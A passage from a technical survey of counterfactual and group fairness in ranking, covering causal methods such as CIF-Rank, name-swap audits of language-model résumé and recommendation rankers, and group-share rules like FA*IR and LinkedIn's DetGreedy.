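This method can estimate the direct effect only if both groups contain people with the same attributes. In the ten-applicant example, no two applicants of different races have the same pair of marks, so we can learn that the direct effect is two points from the ranker's formula but not from the data alone.

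### Three rankings of loan applicants

Wu and colleagues tested the method on the 1,000 people in German Credit. They treated age as the protected attribute and housing as its stand-in, and ranked the applicants in three ways:

| Ranking based on | Direct effect of age | Indirect effect through housing |
|---|---|---|
| Eight attributes, including age and housing | 0.231 | 0.055 |
| The same attributes without age | 0.026 | 0.061 |
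| Credit amount | 0.005 | 0.013 |

The method gives the expected result for the first two rankings, detecting both direct and indirect effects when the formula includes age and only the indirect effect when it doesn't. The second ranking's direct effect should be zero, so the estimate of 0.026 is an error about half as large as the threshold. The correct result for the ranking by credit amount is unknown.

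Three parity measures from Yang and Stoyanovich gave 0.008, 0.070 and 0.109 for the credit-amount ranking. Wu and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.05 to all three and say that the resulting conclusions contradict each other, but the contradiction depends on that choice.

They also correct rankings with an algorithm that changes the average scores as little as possible to bring every effect to 0.05 or below. It then adjusts each person's score by the change for people with the same attributes and sorts again. In the first ranking, both effects fell to 0.050, the limit. FA\*IR, which enforces group shares, left a direct effect of 0.077 and an indirect effect of 0.066, though it changed the order less. Mixing the age groups evenly throughout the credit-amount ranking raised its direct effect from 0.005 to 0.250. This supports the paper's main argument that equal shares can require unequal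 treatment, if one accepts the attributes that explain the original difference.

### One ordering does not determine the scores

A serious problem with the conversion to scores is that no finite set of scores best fits a single strict ordering. Under the Bradley-Terry model, wider gaps between the scores make every observed comparison more probable. Suppose three candidates have scores that are 1 apart and match their order in the list. The product of the three pairwise probabilities is 0.47. Doubling the gaps raises it to 0.76, and doubling them again raises it further. The scores a computer returns therefore depend on when its search stops, or on an added penalty for large scores (regularisation).

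A single ordering also doesn't show how much better one candidate is than the next. If the same procedure starts with equal scores for everyone, it gives the person in third place the same score in every list of 1,000, whether the top three were nearly tied or far apart. Bradley-Terry scores are more informative when there are many comparisons that sometimes disagree, as in a sports league.

Multiplying all the scores by the same factor does not change Wu and colleagues' ratios, because the effect and the average grow together. But the model's scores also have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score in the postcode example doesn't change the gaps between scores, so the probabilities stay the same. However, both ratios fall from 0.086 to 0.032, so they no longer indicate discrimination. In the German Credit experiment, raising every score by a quarter of the favoured group's average would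 bring both reported indirect effects below 0.05. A pay gap doesn't have this problem because a wage of zero means no pay.

Dividing by the spread of the scores, as Wu and colleagues do in a theorem about shortlists, would avoid the problem with the zero. They assume that scores are normally distributed with the same spread for everyone, that the favoured group never has the lower average among people with the same attributes, and that the cut-off is above all these averages. Under these assumptions, a direct effect of a tenth of a standard deviation changes the disfavoured group's chance of clearing the cut-off by at most about 4 percentage points.

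Even with reliable scores, the effects are averages, so they don't show whether a particular person was treated fairly. Suppose race lowers each score in the well-educated half of a group by two points and raises each score in the other half by two. The direct effect is zero, although race changed everyone's score. Kusner and colleagues' criterion would detect this because it applies to each person separately.

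### Ranking everyone as members of one group

Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020), in *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, avoid the conversion by starting from scores that the ranker already uses. They also choose the causal graph in advance instead of inferring it from the data. A revised version, *Causal Intersectionality and Fair Ranking* (2021), adds experiments. Zehlike and colleagues call the method CIF-Rank.

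The titles refer to intersectionality, the study of how disadvantages combine. A shortlist of two white women and two Black men is half women and half Black, but it has no Black women. *A Tutorial On Intersectionality in Fair Rankings* (2025) notes that most fair ranking methods still overlook such combinations. In the model of Yang and colleagues, the effect of being a Black woman can differ from the sum of the effects of being Black and being a woman.

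They apply counterfactual fairness to a person's position. Let A stand for all of a person's protected attributes and X for the other facts. A ranking is counterfactually fair if

P(rank with A set to a is k | X = x, A = a) = P(rank with A set to a′ is k | X = x, A = a)

for every position k, every combination of facts x and a, and every alternative a′, with ties broken at random. A person should therefore have the same chance of coming first, second or last as they would have had in any other group.

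The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the equations of the causal model from the data.
2. Compute the score that each candidate would have had as a member of one reference group, such as Black women, using the same kind of calculation as Kusner and colleagues.
3. Sort by these scores.

The resulting order satisfies the definition if the causal model is right, because each candidate is rescored as if they belonged to the reference group. The model must include every common cause of the variables it links. For example, if motivation raises both a person's strength and their qualification score but the model omits it, the estimated effect of strength on the score will be wrong. Yang and colleagues, like Kusner's team, concede that such assumptions are in general untestable, although particular data can show that they are false.

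### With and without a resolving variable

Their main example is a moving company that ranks applicants by a qualification score based partly on a weightlifting test. Sex affects the score directly, through discrimination, and indirectly, through lifting ability. The company must decide whether lifting ability is a resolving variable, meaning an acceptable ground for the decision even though sex influences it. US employers may be able to defend such a test as a business necessity.

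Suppose men score 10 points higher on lifting than otherwise identical women, and the qualification score equals the lifting score plus 2 points for men. The reference group is women.

| Applicant | Lifting | Original score | Score if lifting is resolving | Score if lifting is non-resolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Ben | 46 | 48 | 46 | 36 |

If lifting is resolving, the method keeps Ben's lifting score and removes only the 2 points for being a man, so he stays first. If lifting is non-resolving, the method also replaces his lifting score with the 36 he would have had as a woman, and Anna comes first. The two cases use the same causal model and differ only in the moral judgement about lifting.

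*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems* (2023) applies path-specific counterfactual fairness to recommendation. Yang and colleagues also allow a variable to be resolving for one attribute but not another. For example, a company might accept differences in lifting ability between the sexes but treat such differences between races as the result of discrimination.

They place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to call a variable resolving. This is a reasonable check on employers, who could otherwise excuse most of a gap by declaring its causes legitimate. But calling a variable non-resolving is a problem when the job needs it, because the company may then rank Ben as though he could not lift more than Anna when he can.

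### Hiring, defendants and medical care

Yang and colleagues simulated 2,000 applicants to the moving company, of whom 37 per cent were women and, independently, 37 per cent were Black. Sex affected lifting and the qualification score, while race affected only the qualification score. They treated lifting as a resolving variable. White men were 40 per cent of the pool but originally made up 62 to 64 per cent of the top 50, 100 and 200. In the new ranking, their share of these lists was only slightly higher than in the pool. Black men's share was 1.5 times their share of the pool, and women remained under-represented because of lifting.

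Black men were selected at a higher rate than white men, which is puzzling because race had no effect on lifting in this simulation. Removing race's direct effect should have given both groups the same chance of selection. The difference suggests that the estimated correction was too large, a possibility the paper does not discuss.

A variant in the 2020 version shows that a group measure can miss discrimination against individuals. Black applicants lose 0.08 points through discrimination, but they score 0.1 points higher on lifting, and each lifting point adds 0.8 to the qualification score, which offsets the loss. Black and white applicants of the same sex therefore have equal average scores, although the ranker still penalises every Black applicant.

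The 2021 version adds age as a protected attribute and scores everyone as if they were the same age. In the original ranking, selection rates fell sharply beginning at about age 50. Quotas for race did not remove this drop, but the causal method largely did.

The first real data set contained 4,162 defendants from COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Yang and colleagues ranked them from low risk to high, as if to decide who should be released or get support first. Black defendants made up 69 per cent of the data but only 54 to 59 per cent of the top 500, 1,000 and 1,500. People disagree about whether prior arrests should be resolving, because police may arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. When Yang and colleagues treated arrests as non-resolving, the top 500 were all Black, but the top 1,000 and 1,500 came close to each group's share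 of the data.

The coarse scale probably explains much of this. In a model that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each group, even a correction of 0.01 moves every Black defendant with a score of 1 ahead of every white defendant with a score of 1. No white defendant can start with a lower score, so a large block of Black defendants comes first. The 2020 version shows a similar effect when arrests are resolving, with no white men in the top 500. Even if the corrected scores are fair in the paper's sense, a tiny difference in scores can exclude a whole group from the top of the list.

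The second real data set, MEPS, is a US survey of medical spending. Yang and colleagues ranked 15,675 people by their total number of doctor visits, hospital visits and nights in hospital, from highest to lowest, as if to decide who should get extra help. In the original ranking, White women had the highest selection rate and Black women the lowest. The new ranking made the rates more equal and brought the groups' average ages in the top 50 closer together. However, use of care is only a rough guide to need, and Yang and colleagues say that judging the result requires knowing why the groups' use differs.

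They measured the cost as the percentage by which the total original score of the top k changed for the worse:

| Data | Loss | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring simulation, lifting resolving | 3–4% | 2020 |
| Hiring simulation, lifting resolving | at most 1% | 2021 |
| COMPAS, arrests resolving | 3–8% | both |
| COMPAS, arrests non-resolving | 3–10% | both |
| MEPS | 13.6–18.8% | 2020 |

The MEPS loss is larger because a few people used far more care than anyone else. MEPS scores range from 0 to 500 and drop sharply after the top 20, so replacing one heavy user adds a lot to the loss. As in the law-school experiment, part of the loss may just be the correction of biased scores. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that a ranker can do well on average quality while systematically demoting one demographic version of an application, so a small loss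 is not evidence of fairness.

### From fair scores to fair ranks

A person's position depends on the whole pool, so fairness in scores and fairness in ranks are different requirements. Fair scores for everyone do give fair ranks when the ranker simply sorts them, because a change of group, for one person or for all, then leaves every score and so the order as it was. (If the scores involve chance, their joint distribution must stay the same, which independent draws guarantee.)

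The scores must be fair for everyone in the pool, though. Suppose Carla's score of 70 does not depend on her sex, but Dan's score of 72 includes 5 points for being a man. If both had been women, Dan would have scored 67 and Carla would have come first, so her rank is unfair even though her own score is fair.

Ranks can be fair even when the scores behind them are not. If Eva scores 90 and her nearest rival scores 70, she comes first even if she would have scored 95 as a man. Her rank in this pool is fair under the definition of Yang and colleagues. But if a rival who scores 92 joins the pool, Eva comes second, when as a man she would have come first. A ranker that sorts fixed scores therefore produces fair ranks in every possible pool only if the scores are fair. An auditor who sees only one list may miss a bias that affects the next one.

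Position still matters most to Eva, because a penalty that never changes anyone's place doesn't affect who gets an interview. The choice between the two standards therefore depends on whether we are judging a particular list or a ranker that people will use again.

The result of a fairness test can also depend on whether it changes one person's gender or everyone's. Suppose a ranker takes 5 points from every woman, and two women have final scores of 60 and 57. If both had been men, they would have scored 65 and 62 and ranked in the same order. But if only the woman in second place had been a man, that applicant would have scored 62 and come first. A test that changes everyone's gender together would miss the penalty in this pool.

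The difference is larger when the ranker uses the whole list instead of scoring each person separately. Suppose two men score 80 and 70, two women score 60 and 50, and sex has no effect on the scores. The ranker puts the highest-scoring man and the highest-scoring woman in the top two places, then ranks everyone else by score.

| Candidate's score | Rank as things are | Rank if only the woman with 60 were a man | Rank if everyone's sex were changed |
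|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 60 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 50 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

If only the woman with 60 had been a man, she would fall to last place, and the woman with 50 would move from last place to second although nothing about her had changed. If everyone's sex were changed, the woman with 60 would stay second. The quota therefore fails the test when one candidate changes and passes it when all of them do. Yang and colleagues' formula leaves unclear whether the other candidates change too. Their method passes both versions because it removes everyone's actual group before sorting, but anyone who applies the definition to another ranker has to choose a version.

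### Which reference group?

Yang and colleagues call the choice of reference group "essentially arbitrary" and leave its effects for later work. In their additive model, one can prove that it usually doesn't affect the order. The model for the qualification score Y is

Y = b₀ + b₁X + gG + rR + hGR + e

where X is lifting, G is 1 for women, R is 1 for Black applicants, h is the extra effect of being both, and e is everything else about the person. If lifting is resolving, X and e stay as they are, and the reference group determines only gG + rR + hGR. That sum is the same for every candidate, so changing the reference group adds the same number to every score. If lifting is non-resolving, the reference group also adds a constant to everyone's lifting score, and the order still does not change.

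Ranking Anna and Ben as men confirms this. If lifting is resolving, their scores become 42 and 48, so Ben is first. If it is non-resolving, their scores become 52 and 48, so Anna is first. Both orders are the same as when the reference group was women.

Even in this model, the choice of reference sex can affect the ranking. Suppose the company accepts racial differences in lifting but not differences between the sexes. The method then computes how much each person would lift with their own race but the reference sex. If race affects lifting more among women than among men, choosing women as the reference widens the gap between Black and white applicants and can change their order.

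The choice also matters when groups have different slopes. For MEPS, Yang and colleagues estimated separately for each group how use of care changes with age. In a made-up example, visits rise by 0.1 per year of age in one group and 0.3 in another. Frank is 30 and makes 4 more visits than is usual for his age and group, while Grace is 60 and makes the usual number.

| Reference slope | Frank | Grace | First |
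|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 visits per year | 7 | 6 | Frank |
| 0.3 visits per year | 13 | 18 | Grace |

Both rankings satisfy the definition, so it doesn't determine who should get help first. Yang and colleagues suggest averaging each person's scores over all the groups as an alternative. That would put Grace first by 12 to 10, but this choice also needs a reason. When slopes differ, whoever runs the ranking should publish the reference group along with the causal model and the list of resolving variables.

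### Later tests in recruitment

The method needs everyone's protected attributes when it ranks them, and European data protection law restricts the use of such data. As a partial solution, Yang and colleagues tried training a ranker on corrected data and applying it to new applicants. On the simulated hiring data, they measured average precision, a score for how well a ranker recovers the correct top k. An ordinarily trained ranker scored 77 per cent. When lifting was treated as non-resolving, the fair ranker scored 91 per cent if they also corrected the new applicants' data, but only 27 per cent if they did not. The proof of fairness also depends on that correction.

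Rus, de Rijke and Yates (2023), in *Counterfactual Representations for Intersectional Fair Ranking in Recruitment*, tested the method on online biographies from 28 occupations. The bias favoured men among software engineers and women among dietitians. A single causal model for all the occupations mixed these biases together, and it raised the share of the top ten only for European men, in seven occupations. Separate models worked better. Among yoga teachers, they reduced the share of top ten places held by women with African, Asian or Latin American names from 52 to 24 per cent, close to an equal share for each of the four groups. With the single model, the women's share stayed at 52 per cent.

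In *A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People* (2024), Rus, Yates and de Rijke trained a ranker on corrected data and tested it on uncorrected data. On the biographies, the under-represented sex gained places in the top ten in 13 occupations and lost places in 8, and its average share rose from 20 to 22 per cent. On profiles from XING, a professional networking site, the under-represented sex gained in 22 of 44 occupations and lost in 17. The training data was sometimes biased in the opposite direction from the test data. Small samples may be one reason, since XING provided 40 profiles per occupation and only about 24 were used for training.

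Both studies measure success mainly by each group's share of the top ten. This shows whether the method makes lists more diverse, but it doesn't test whether the method makes them counterfactually fair. A direct test would need the true counterfactual scores, which exist only in simulations.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) addresses uncertainty about the causal graph itself, but for classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions. It changes each person's protected attribute, recomputes their other data, and counts how many decisions switch. A version for rankings would also have to specify whether the rest of the pool changes, and whether a move from first place to second counts as much as one from 40th to 41st.

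## Swapping names and attributes in language-model rankings

Yang and colleagues' definition compares a candidate's rank with the rank the same person would have had in another group, which nobody can observe outside a simulation. In an attribute-swap test, the tester instead changes the name or a stated trait on a résumé, leaves the rest of the text unchanged, reruns the ranker and checks whether the candidate's rank changes. The test needs no causal model or access to the ranker's code, and it is now the most common way to test language models for counterfactual fairness.

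### From employers to language models

Swapping names and attributes is a method from labour economics, where researchers run correspondence audits by sending employers made-up applications that differ only in a signal such as the name, then comparing how many get replies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the reply rate by 2.1 percentage points. Testing software this way is cheaper and more exact than testing employers, because a tester can run every version of every résumé through the same ranker.

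Wilson and Caliskan applied name swapping to résumé ranking in 2024. They tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers, and ranked résumés by how close their numbers were to those of a job advertisement. They pooled versions of the résumés with names from different groups, took the highest-ranked few per cent, and tested whether each group had an equal share. This group measure doesn't show how a new name affects one candidate's chances.

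In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured exclusion, the share of the original top n who drop out when their names change. They generated 525 résumés without names and gave them first names typical of Black or White women or men, always with the surname Williams. Across four commercial embedding models, changing the race or sex signalled by the names pushed out an average of 46 per cent of the top five. The models favoured different groups. White women were the largest group in the top tenth 48 per cent of the time with a model from Cohere, while White men were the largest group 73 per cent of the time with one from Mistral.

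Edits that should not matter, such as swapping in another name from the same group, adding ten typing errors or removing the line breaks, sometimes changed the rankings about as much as a change of race or sex. An exclusion rate of 46 per cent therefore mostly reflects the ranker's sensitivity to small edits, and only the amount above the rate for a harmless edit is evidence of bias.

### Scoring each candidate alone

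The simplest test shows the model one résumé at a time. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymised résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five older models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, each played two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. In each role, they estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation. The study planned almost 1.5 million requests. The male versions got the higher average salary estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent.

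Besides a man's name, the male versions had a male title, male pronouns and words such as "decisive", while the female versions had words such as "empathetic". To separate the effect of the wording from that of the name, title and pronouns, Keita and colleagues tested every combination of the two on 300 résumés with four of the models. With the wording held fixed, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate in three models, by 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, and the senior expert's in only one, by 2.0 per cent. Masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, by 1.0 to 2.9 per cent. Changing everything together would have made an effect that came largely from the wording look like an effect of the name.

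The gap also depends on the instructions. It grew in eight of the ten combinations when the models were told to base the salary only on the name, though the prompt still included the whole résumé.

For *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), who work for the freelance marketplace Malt, invented 10,800 profiles of software developers. The profiles covered every combination of skills, experience, price, reputation and other traits, with first names that suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated each profile against 16 project descriptions, scoring each of the 172,800 pairs three times. Sex and ethnicity had very little effect on the average score compared with experience or a record on the platform. But the model weighted qualifications differently for different groups, which the average does not show.

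*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the study most like an employer audit. It matched invented applicants to 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and compared 48,048 male-female pairs. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) notes that the direction of bias in this study reversed between older and newer models. A finding of no bias in one model is therefore weak evidence that its successor is unbiased.

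None of these results is a rank. A small change in score can leave a candidate's rank unchanged or move it a long way, depending on how close the other candidates' scores are.

### Replacing one candidate in a pool

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, measured both scores and ranks. They sorted 572 real CVs by occupation into 11 pools of 41 to 65 CVs. A model scored each CV separately from 0 to 100 on a fixed set of criteria. For each test, they added one line to the top of one CV, either a statement such as "Gender: Female" or a name. They then scored that CV again and returned it to its pool, leaving the other scores unchanged.

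The study tested two general models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and two "decision models", JEV and Laya, which assign probabilities to a fixed set of answers and don't generate text. It also scored the unchanged CVs seven times to see how much the top five varied by chance.

| Model | Top five lost in an ordinary rerun | Top five lost after adding a name or trait |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 2.9% | 0–8.2% |
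| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 3.7–14.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 24.5–50.0% |
| Laya | 0% | 11.8–23.5% |

JEV hardly varies between runs, so the test could detect very small effects. The largest difference in score between two groups was 0.37 points out of 100, and no group moved by as much as 0.4 places on average. Even at the highest exclusion rate, only about three more people were displaced than in a rerun, out of 55 total places.

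The two GPT models showed no statistically significant effect on scores or ranks, but this is weak evidence of fairness because their results were noisy enough that a bias as small as JEV's could go undetected. The noise also gives applicants near the cut-off a different fairness complaint, because the same CV can make the shortlist on one run and miss it on the next.

With GPT-6.1 Sol, adding a name displaced fewer people than an ordinary rerun did, but the two columns are not quite comparable. A rerun rescores everybody, so people can lose their place because a rival's score rose, whereas the swap rescores only one person. A better baseline would rescore one unchanged CV at a time while keeping rivals' scores fixed.

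Laya gives the same answer every time, but almost any added line moved a candidate down by one or two places, including lines for White and male candidates. It was also barely better than chance at telling suitable applicants from unsuitable ones.

The useful comparison is between two CVs with different added lines, because comparing either one with the original mixes the effect of the group with the effect of adding any line. With JEV, adding a man's name lowered a candidate by 0.37 places on average and adding a woman's name lowered them by 0.12, so the difference due to sex is 0.25 places.

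An average of rank changes can also hide movement. If one person rises ten places and another falls ten, the average change is zero, but the average size of the change is ten. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), who mostly work for the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, used the second measure in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They ranked 100 synthetic candidates for five jobs with an embedding model, then added signals of sex, age, residence, language or disability. Changes in score and in membership of the top k stayed within their tolerance for all nine treatments, but the average size of the rank change gave some borderline results. One of these was for the neutral version, which had no added signal, so bias can't explain all of them.

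### Ranking candidates together

Many users paste several résumés into one prompt and ask the model to rank them. The model can then compare the candidates directly, and an edit to one résumé can change everyone's place. In Martin Lukk's benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked appeals side by side.

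Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 12 profiles and 40 names for each field. When the models rated profiles one at a time, every name appeared on every profile.

In the most obvious version of the joint test, the models ranked four copies of one profile under names that suggest four races. They could declare ties, and they tied the candidates every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties show only that the models treat identical applications as equal. When asked in a separate session what the request was for, the models described 89 per cent of these lists as a test of fairness or bias. The result does not show how they would rank applicants who really differ.

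The disguised version used four profiles of different quality. Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each place in the prompt. No single list then looks like an audit, and averaging over many lists isolates the effect of the name. They found no reversal. Over 750 hiring lists, the average ranks of Black and White names differed by 0.008 places (95 per cent interval −0.044 to 0.060). In the separate ratings, Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5, which was not significant after correction for the 36 planned comparisons.

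Being listed first in the prompt improved rank by 0.11 places. This estimate is larger than the one for any race or sex, although the data cannot establish which effect is actually larger. *Can AI Judge You?* found a stronger preference for one position in some models, so tests of joint rankings need to rotate the order as well as the names.

To check that their method could detect bias, they planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings. When the planted gap was 0.50 places, the method estimated 0.48, but it could not reliably tell a gap of 0.10 from zero. The evidence against a penalty is strongest for hiring, where the estimate is much more precise, but that estimate applies only to rankings that allow ties. If a model must put one of two equal candidates first, the name might decide which.

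One side test in the study shows how easily a swap can go wrong. Applications with Black names got an average rating of 3.01 and those with White names 3.43, but this gap of 0.42 was misleading because the names were spread unevenly and the Black names had landed on weaker applications. When ratings were compared for the same applications, the wording being tested changed the gap by only 0.01.

### Changing the person who asks

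Language models also recommend films, books and jobs, and a test of these recommendations can change the person who receives them. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (Cui, Wang and Ning, 2026) adapts counterfactual fairness to this case by requiring that a user's chance of getting each possible list be the same as if their sex or race had been different. The paper describes an earlier test, CFaiRLLM, which compares the list for a neutral prompt with the list for a prompt that also states the user's sex or age.

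This requires a measure of how far apart two lists are. One could count the titles they share, but that ignores the order. Rank-biased overlap goes down both lists together and asks at each depth d what share of the first d items they have in common. Call that share A(d). The measure gives each depth a weight that shrinks by a factor p, often 0.9:

RBO = (1 − p) × sum over depths d of p^(d − 1) × A(d)

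Suppose a man gets the films A, B, C and a woman with the same history gets B, A, D:

| Depth | Shared so far | A(d) | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | A, B | 1 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 3 | A, B | 0.667 | 0.081 | 0.054 |

The total is 0.144, and two identical lists would get only 0.100 + 0.090 + 0.081 = 0.271, because the weights add up to 1 only if the lists never end. For lists of length K they add up to 1 − p^K. Dividing by that number gives a normalised overlap of 0.144/0.271, or 0.53. Changes near the top lower the overlap more. Swapping the first two films of A, B, C gives a normalised overlap of 0.63, while swapping the last two gives 0.83.

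Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, used one minus this overlap to test six open-weight models on films, books and games. They gave each model a list of things a user had liked and asked for ten recommendations, changing only one sentence, for example from "The user is a woman" to "The user is a man". Their printed formula is not normalised, so with p = 0.9 and ten items it would give identical lists a difference of 0.35, yet they report differences as low as 0.074. They must have calculated something else, probably a normalised version, and which formula they used needs to be settled before anyone compares their figures with another study's.

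On films, the average difference was 0.45 for sex, 0.63 for age and 0.71 for race. On games, the order was reversed, with 0.68 for sex, 0.58 for age and 0.41 for race. The difference for race ranged from 0.074 for one model on games to 0.983 for another on films, a value that means the lists were almost completely different.

These effects are much larger than those in the hiring studies, but they are harder to interpret. Swapping an irrelevant sentence, such as whether the user is left-handed, would show how much of the change any new wording would cause. A different list is also not necessarily a worse one. Lu and colleagues measured how well each list matched the genres the user liked, and the average gap between the two versions ranged from 0.03 to 0.31. But they ignored the direction of the gap, so it doesn't show which group got the better recommendations.

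Cui and colleagues measure how well a small program can guess a user's sex or age from the model's internal representation of the prompt, which is easier to compute than a comparison of the ranked lists. If the program does no better than chance, they count the model as fair. Lu and colleagues' results cast doubt on this shortcut, so comparing the lists themselves is safer. Changes inside the model correlated only weakly with changes in the list, from −0.15 to 0.38. When Lu and colleagues removed the signal of sex from several layers of one model, the internal difference fell almost eightfold, but the difference between the lists rose from 0.36 to 0.76.

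### What a swap detects

A swap shows whether a signal of sex or race directly affects the ranking. It does not change other parts of the résumé that sex or race may have influenced, such as schooling, job titles and career breaks. Kusner and colleagues' criterion requires changing those too. A ranker that rewards an unbroken career could pass every name swap and still rank women lower because they have taken more breaks.

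The two tests can give opposite results. In the red car example, the insurer that sets prices by colour alone passes a swap of race, although its prices are counterfactually unfair. The counterfactually fair insurer uses race to correct for colour, so it fails the swap, because changing the driver's recorded race but not the car changes the price by $200. A ranker that raises women's scores to make up for biased references would fail a name swap for the same reason.

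Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to measure the effects that a name swap misses. They used US population statistics to build 60,800 résumés for five occupations, so that education and experience vary with sex and race roughly as they do among real workers. They then split the effect of the protected attribute on a model's score into a part that goes through education and experience, a part that goes through name and address, and any remaining direct effect. Suppose men score 4 points higher on average, 3 because of longer experience and 1 because of their names. A name swap detects only the 1 point due to names. Whether the other 3 are acceptable depends on whether experience counts as a resolving variable. The usual audit data are made by adding names at random to existing résumés, which removes the link between group and experience. Yu and colleagues therefore argue that such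 data cannot be used to measure the effect that goes through experience. Their own estimates depend on assumptions, for example that a surname depends only on race.

A name is also an imprecise signal. Fashions in first names change, so Yu and colleagues choose names by age as well as sex, and Ul Haq and colleagues warn that names can also suggest nationality and social class. If the Black names in a test suggest a lower social class than the White names, the test can't separate the effect of race from that of class. Using many names for each group helps only if those names don't share the same associations.

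A model may not recognise the group that a profile is meant to indicate. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify a candidate's racial or ethnic group from full profiles. The models were right at least 98.5 per cent of the time for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 8 per cent for the White versions, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A gap in results between Black and White versions may therefore come from comparing a résumé that signals a race with one that doesn't.

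Results can depend on how a candidate's group is signalled. JEV gave candidates described as Asian almost the same score as those described as White, but scored Asian names 0.11 points lower than White names. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that models respond more similarly to different groups signalled in the same way than to one group signalled in different ways, and that dialect differs most from the other signals. A ranker that ignores names may therefore still react to the way an applicant writes. Results from India are also mixed. *Can AI Judge You?* cites one study in which models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, and another in which changing names that signal caste, region or gender in interview transcripts had no significant effect.

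## Why many rankings are held to group standards instead

Designers of ranking systems set targets for groups more often than standards for individuals, and they usually know about both options. In 2016, Yang and Stoyanovich described individual and group fairness as the two main options, then based their measures on statistical parity, a group standard. A year later, *FA\*IR* also chose group fairness, because legal tests often depend on whether a group is under-represented among people who receive a benefit.

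Official targets also tend to be percentages. The paper cites a goal that 12 per cent of workers in US federal agencies be people with disabilities, and a Spanish law that requires women to make up at least 40 per cent of candidates in larger voting districts. A group standard can use such a number directly, whereas a similarity metric or a causal model doesn't take it as an input.

### Testing every prefix

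The coin-toss test in *FA\*IR* takes a minimum share p for the protected group and a significance level α. A ranking fails if some prefix has so few protected candidates that a coin weighted at p would produce that few with a probability of α or less.

In a XING search for copywriters, the top ten contained one woman, in seventh place. If p is 0.4 and α is 0.1, a list may start with four men, because that would happen by chance 13 per cent of the time. A fifth man lowers the probability to 0.6⁵, or 7.8 per cent, so the ranking fails at position 5. A search for economists also had one woman in the top ten, but she came first. That ranking does not fail until position 9, where the probability of one woman or none falls to 7.1 per cent.

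Testing many prefixes gives a fair ranking many chances to fail, so each test needs a stricter threshold. Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *hyperFA\*IR*, calculate that with 100 candidates, 30 of them protected, keeping the overall chance of wrongly failing a fair ranking to 10 per cent requires a threshold of 1.59 per cent at each prefix.

Their main change is to replace the coin with draws from the actual pool. A coin has no memory, but a real pool runs out. Suppose a conference has ten applicants, three of them protected, and the first five places all go to unprotected applicants. With a coin weighted at 0.3, the probability is 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent, so the list passes at α = 0.1. Drawing from the pool without replacement gives 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6, or 8.3 per cent, so the list fails. The coin test would not object until position 7, by which time every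 unprotected applicant would stand above every protected one. (These figures leave out the correction for multiple tests.)

The finite-pool test also covers the bottom of the list, because too many protected candidates near the top leave too few for the lower positions. In one group of university students ranked by grades, women were over-represented. A random order of the same students would be at least as uneven only 1.68 per cent of the time, so the ranking failed the finite-pool test, although it passed the coin test.

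Cartier van Dissel and colleagues mention individual fairness but choose demographic parity as their goal. They explain that merit-based criteria would need a model of how useful each candidate is, which they leave for later work.

### LinkedIn Talent Search

The best-documented group rule in use is for LinkedIn Talent Search, which recruiters use to find candidates. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) describe it in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. For each search, the target shares of women and men are their shares of the members who match the search. In the first k positions, the minimum number of candidates from each group is k times its target share, rounded down, and the maximum is the same number rounded up.

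The DetGreedy algorithm fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, it takes that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate among the groups still below their maximums.

When DetGreedy ranks Singh and Joachims's six job seekers, it puts the highest-scoring man first because neither sex has a minimum yet. Second place must go to a woman, third goes to a man because his score is higher, and the sexes keep alternating. Every prefix of the ranking meets the minimum for each sex, but average exposure is 0.47 for the women and 0.63 for the men. Repeating the search does not help the women, because DetGreedy does not randomize which sex goes first.

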